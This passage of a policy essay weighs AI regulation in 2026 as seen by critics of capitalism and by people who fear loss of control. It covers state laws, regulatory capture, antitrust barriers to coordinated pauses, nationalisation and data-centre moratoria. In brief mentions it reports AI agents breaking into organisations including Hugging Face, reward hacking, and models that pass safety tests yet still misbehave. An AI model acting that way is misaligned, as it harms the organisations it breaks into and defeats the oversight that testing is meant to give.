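| California AB 1405 | yes, against auditors, from 2029 | only when an auditor examines them | rules for auditors, no duty to hire one |
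| White House accord | no | yes | promised by the companies |

Congress may fill some of the gaps. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". None of the American measures in the table grants this power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to include extra audits and disclosures for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses from January, but to enact the bill they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

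The state laws do little about governments' own projects. Illinois regulates only developers that are people or nongovernmental organisations, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. That seems a serious omission given the example of the Sverdlovsk laboratory.

### Do the companies write their own rules?

*Regulatory capture* means that a law or agency ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. It is natural to suspect this here, because AI companies have supported several of these measures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of New York's act. The leaders of six companies signed the White House accord.

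Critics say the companies support rules that require what they already do. The safety plans in the state laws grew out of developers' own voluntary frameworks, so the companies have to change little to comply, and they can point to the mild law when someone proposes a stricter one. The companies say they support rules for everyone because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, which is consistent with the race models.

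The Illinois act applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, and its audits and most of its other demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The charge that big companies welcome rules their small rivals can't afford therefore doesn't fit it very well.

A better test is whether a law imposes burdens that the companies opposed. The June order did badly on this test. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and the final order allowed 30. According to an adviser quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump put off signing the earlier draft after the industry objected.

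New York's act also became weaker. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The maximum fines were to fall from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. These changes are consistent with capture, but a governor might also weaken a bill to match California's, so it matters who asked for each change.

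SB 813 is harder to interpret. An earlier version might have protected certified developers in court, according to a bill-tracking summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the signed law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. Developers lost a valuable protection but also avoided any duty to be audited. AB 1405 passed even though the California Chamber of Commerce had told legislators that it was "in strong opposition" to the bill as drafted, Citizen Portal reports. But the Chamber represents businesses of every kind, so its defeat is weak evidence about the AI developers.

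The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could be a cleaner test. The version introduced in July would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive. If developers who liked the July version oppose the new one, they probably valued the earlier version partly as protection from the states. They could reply that they only want to avoid 50 different sets of rules, but then they ought to accept a national law as strict as the strictest state's. A company that rejects both the new version and such a law is hard to defend against the charge of capture.

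Both camps have already opposed an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act. It offered audits twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In addition, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. People who worry about rent-setting software and those who worry about rogue agents can both lose if Congress forbids the states to act.

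### What these rules leave undone

A developer could obey all these laws and still put millions of people out of work. Illinois law measures a catastrophe by the deaths, injuries and property damage from a single incident. It therefore doesn't count lost careers, or gradual disempowerment, which would involve no single incident. In the earlier example where wages collapsed, every company could have received a perfect audit report. The rules don't change who owns the models or who receives the profits, so a critic of capitalism has good reason to regard them as a small part of what is needed.

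They leave an equally large gap for people worried about misalignment. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but, as Jose and Stastny found with interviews, a model can do well on a test and still misbehave. Liability and fines encourage developers to buy existing safety measures, and perhaps to fund research into new ones, but they can't guarantee that the research will succeed. If nothing could reduce the 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, a charge for the full risk would be $100 billion. A company that expected to earn $60 billion from the model would then do better not to build it, but a rival in a country without the charge could still build one.

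## Where the remedies conflict

Audits, liability and incident reports leave the AI companies in private hands and let them keep building more capable models. Many people in both camps want more than that, but the further measures they favour start to conflict. People who blame capitalism may want to break up or nationalise the companies. People who fear loss of control want AI development to slow down, whoever is doing it, and may prefer a few large developers to many small ones because a few can more easily agree to slow down.

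### Breaking up the companies

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a small oligopoly controls the technology on which AI applications depend, even though the market for those applications looks lively, with new companies appearing all the time. It warns that an unregulated oligopoly will do economic, social and political damage and weaken national security. If the problem is that a few companies have too much power, breaking up the largest ones is an obvious response.

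In Armstrong's race model, breaking up the leading developer could be disastrous. A leader with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1 keeps a safety level of 0.6. If a court split that leader into two equally capable rivals, neither would have a lead, so both would end up taking no precautions.

But a break-up can weaken a large company without creating another frontier developer. If a court made Google sell its AI laboratory, Google would lose power and the number of laboratories would stay the same. The laboratory would then need its own investors, however, and might hurry to please them. *An Antimonopoly Approach* itself predicts that rules set in advance will work better than antitrust cases brought after the event. Safety rules also apply in advance, so the two camps agree more about regulating large companies than about breaking them up.

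### When rivals agree to slow down

Antitrust law also makes it risky for companies to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. These usually include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could count as one because the companies agree not to develop or release something.

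Safety might not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, with triple damages if the company lost.

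The legal risk depends on how the pause works.

| Type of pause | Do rivals make an agreement? | Risk under American antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | no | low |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | arguably | uncertain |
| Developers promise one another to pause | yes | high |
| A statute makes every developer stop at the same threshold | no | very low |

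A pause among rivals needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but all of these also help to prove that an agreement exists.

European law is similar but has a written exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Such an agreement is lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it has to and leaves substantial competition. A 2023 regulation, which Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats joint research more leniently. Two laboratories might be able to use it to develop safety tests together. The regulation generally excludes agreements to limit output, so a pause would have to qualify under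 Article 101's exception.

Two European cases suggest how competition regulators might treat an agreement between companies to pause AI development. In 1999 the European Commission let makers of washing machines agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because this would benefit the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause is more like the washing-machine agreement, because its purpose would be to keep a harmful product off the market. But nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI the way the washing-machine makers could measure the electricity they would save.

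In September 2026 Amodei asked the American government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for one. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

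People who agree on little else opposed the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". In November, most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition.

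The suspicion has a good economic basis. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $50 billion a year, spend $20 billion on serving customers and $25 billion on developing the next model, and make a profit of $5 billion. If only one stopped development, it would soon lose customers to its rival's better model. If both stopped for a year, each could make a profit of $30 billion from its existing models. They would gain from this pause even if AI were perfectly safe. A government could remove much of the temptation by requiring each company to put the $25 billion it saved into safety research.

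On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow AI development, which they said would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their case relies largely on public statements by the other companies' leaders agreeing with an essay by Amodei, which seem thin evidence of a binding pact. But a company that did sign a binding pact could expect a much stronger lawsuit.

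Antitrust worries may already have limited safety testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models that were already public, which the International Center for Law & Economics cites as a possible effect of those worries. Outsiders know least about unreleased models, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one. American officials say the law already leaves room for cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. It adds that the government's 2014 statement allowing companies to share information about cyberattacks doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development.

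Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that makes every developer stop when its models reach specified capabilities, because developers that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Critics of capitalism should prefer this too, since elected legislators, not chief executives, would set the terms. But Congress might take years to pass such a statute, or never pass it.

### Taking the laboratories into public hands

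In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, some people on the left argued that the government should nationalise the leading laboratories. In a mild version of this proposal, officials would work inside the companies, as they do at weapons contractors, and could stop dangerous projects. In a stronger version, only a public laboratory with a duty to serve the public could develop frontier models. Supporters say that private owners will keep taking risks while other people suffer the consequences, and that models trained on humanity's writing should belong to everyone. They also think the United States can't credibly negotiate a slowdown with China unless it controls its own laboratories.

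The point about China should appeal most to people who fear losing control of AI. A treaty would be worthless if an American company could ignore it. But a government can stop a company without owning it, just as it can ground a private airline's planes. A licence that it could suspend might be enough.

The usual objection is that nationalisation would give the technology to whoever is in power. In September, President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A public laboratory under his control would hardly have moved more slowly than Anthropic. Supporters reply that the president already has great power over AI companies, so building democratic institutions would be better than leaving him to use that power as he likes.

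That is a fair description of the president's influence, but government ownership would add to it. The government could choose a laboratory's managers and classify its research. Jacob Coxon could leave Anthropic and tell 100 million people what he thought, while someone who left a secret state project might go to prison for saying the same. A charter could protect the laboratory's independence on paper, but even supporters warn that this independence might not survive in practice, because the Supreme Court has given presidents more power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

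Nationalisation could also replace a race between companies with a more hostile one between states. Merging three American laboratories would stop them racing one another, but China might think the merged laboratory was a weapons project. Such projects can continue after the original reason for them has gone. The United States began building an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, but the project continued.

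Even an ideal public laboratory would face reward hacking if it trained its models the way companies do. It could give its researchers more time, which might help a lot, but only if the government didn't feel it was in a race of its own.

### A state that lives on AI dividends

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half of the AI companies' stock into a public fund is meant to share the profits. Some supporters of nationalisation dislike the plan because a state that paid for social programmes with AI profits would be reluctant to slow AI down.

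American states have faced a similar conflict over tobacco. Under a 1998 settlement, cigarette makers pay them every year, in amounts that depend partly on sales. In 2003, an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict. Attorneys general from more than 30 states supported the company's effort to reduce the bond because they feared the company would miss its payments to their states.

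A public AI fund could have a much larger effect. Suppose the companies are worth $4 trillion, the fund owns half, and a year's pause would reduce their value by a quarter. The fund would lose $500 billion, or roughly $1,500 for every American. A senator who voted for the pause would have to explain that loss to voters.

On the other hand, if the fund's shares carried votes, it could order the companies to slow down. It could also end its dependence on AI by selling the shares and investing in the whole world economy, much as Norway invests its oil money. But it would then lose its votes, so it would be hard for the public to get both control of the companies and an income that doesn't depend on them from the same shares.

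Supporters of nationalisation cite two polls to show that most Americans agree with them. In one, 44% said every citizen should own an equal share of AI and robotics, but that is not a majority, and respondents were answering about a hypothetical scenario with vast job losses. In the other, by the polling firm Verasight, 69% supported taking half of AI companies' stock into public ownership, which suggests public support for Senator Sanders's fund. By supporters' accounts, neither poll included a question about whether the government should run the laboratories, so they are weak evidence of public support for full nationalisation.

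### Pausing, pacing and steering

Many of the well-known appeals of 2026 asked for less than a pause. In July, over 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they wanted the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories wanted a pause to be possible later but didn't want one now.

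Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators. Second, developers and governments in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* stresses that Amodei did not propose a moratorium. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would stay ahead. That could make the third step harder, because China has little reason to accept a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead.

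In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of a self-improving AI and urged the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to intervene. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated a deal with China.

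Senator Sanders asked for a full pause. In the summer he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, urging them to stop developing AI and warning that senators would act if they didn't. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could spend 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

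The effect of a ban on superintelligence would depend heavily on how the term is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower standard than far exceeding the best humans. A lawyer could argue that models already on sale meet it, particularly if "human" means an average person. If that argument succeeded, the bill would ban products that millions of people use, and the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. A narrower definition would make the ban easier to defend, but developers could get closer to the danger before it applied.

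Schneier and Nathan Sanders would steer AI with taxes and other reforms instead of slowing it. They oppose a pause in research because they think such proposals treat AI's problems as technological and neglect the social system behind them. A pause would indeed do little about the current distribution of power. Employers could keep replacing staff with existing models, and the leading companies might keep their lead.

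But steering takes time, and a slower pace would provide some. Felstead reports that METR has found the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in the two years a tax law might take to pass, and AI could then complete tasks 64 times as long. If each doubling took eight months, the tasks would be only eight times as long, and legislators would have a better idea of what they were taxing. Nathan Sanders and Schneier could therefore support some slowing for their own reasons, if they thought it was achievable.

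### Limits on data centres

A moratorium on new data centres seems to appeal to many critics of the AI boom, but not all. Local opponents complain about noise, water and electricity use, and the effect on their towns' character. The political theorist Jodi Dean regards their resistance as class struggle. Her *AI is Capital* cites the journalist Karen Hao's figure that resistance stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centres in 2025. Dean argues that a shortage of computing power raises the price of AI, which makes replacing workers less attractive. Senator Sanders wants both a national moratorium and a pause for safety. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather make companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI.

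Different objections to data centres call for different rules. A company could build a data centre in an empty desert, power it with its own solar panels and use hardly any water. This would satisfy most local and environmental objections, but the company could still train a dangerous model there. People worried about controlling AI would care much more about the data centre's computing power than about its location.

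A town's moratorium may only move a data center to another town. A national one would be harder to avoid, though companies could still build abroad. They could also shift computers they already have from serving customers to training. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 40 for training and 60 for customers. It planned to double both, but a moratorium stops it. If it keeps the same split, training gets 40 units instead of the planned 80. If it thinks the AI race matters more than revenue, it can still use 80 for training and leave 20 for customers.

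A moratorium on new data centers would probably slow the use of AI more than it slowed frontier training, at least at first. That would suit someone who worries mainly about jobs. Over several years, a strict national limit could constrain training too, because companies have only so many computers they can shift from serving customers to training. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, and a limit on data centers wouldn't prevent that. A direct limit on large training runs would better address the danger from frontier AI, but it wouldn't lower electricity bills.

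### An alliance and its limits

The Sanders–Casar bill shows that people from the two camps can work together. Two leading progressives wrote it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among its supporters. The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If the new Democratic Congress passes it, President Trump could still veto it.

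Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose a stranger alliance. They respond to an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents may be dangerous, because the public might need a few accidents before it would support a ban on risky research. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it would be ethical to let accidents happen for this reason, and they fear that no useful warning would come in time. They would use job losses instead. If AI replaced people quickly in many countries at once, unions and threatened small businesses could together demand an international ban on frontier research. The ban would also protect people from extinction, even if most of its supporters only wanted to save their jobs.

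This depends on the losses being sudden. If they came slowly, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," and therefore suggest that AI safety advocates might at first support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a basic income.

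They recognise many of the problems. Mass unemployment might lead to authoritarian government, increase the risk of war and give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI. A labour movement that won a ban might also prohibit alignment research, for fear that it would bring the machines back. Some advocates would have to speed up automation while others organised its victims. The plan could fail if people found out about it, and it has already been published in a journal.

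The plan may also have the order of events wrong. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation to come before truly dangerous models, because investors need to see profits before they pay for more research. They may still be right about models that could threaten humanity. But by late 2026, AI agents had broken into several organisations, while employment figures showed no widespread job losses. The break-ins were the main reason for the pauses in training and the calls for new laws. Safety advocates who want unions as allies could support protections for workers now, which would give the unions a reason to trust them.

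The left has other reasons for distrust. Savage Minds accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to have it both ways by predicting terror from their own models and then proposing how to regulate it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says the danger comes from "technofascists" and that there is no risk of superintelligence. Someone who believes that has no reason to make concessions for a treaty on superintelligence, but might still vote for a pause to weaken the companies.

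Dean reaches a similar position through a different argument. She says that a person who talks to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is talking to capital, which is indifferent to what its words mean. A perfectly aligned Claude would still be capital, so solving the technical problem would not remove her objection. One reader replied that AI under common ownership would give people more free time. Another comment answered that the development of AI rules out that future.

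People worried about control in turn complain that the left wouldn't take the technology seriously. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the left had "completely abdicated their role" in discussions of humanity's long-term future, according to Transformer. They may also fear that their allies would settle for narrower measures. A law that stopped employers from replacing staff with AI would satisfy many unions, but laboratories could keep developing more powerful models in private.

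If researchers found a reliable way to align AI, many safety advocates would want to lift a ban on AI development, while workers would have more to fear because employers could finally trust the machines. An alliance between the two groups could prepare for this by agreeing on conditions for resuming development, including who would own the systems and how people without work would live.
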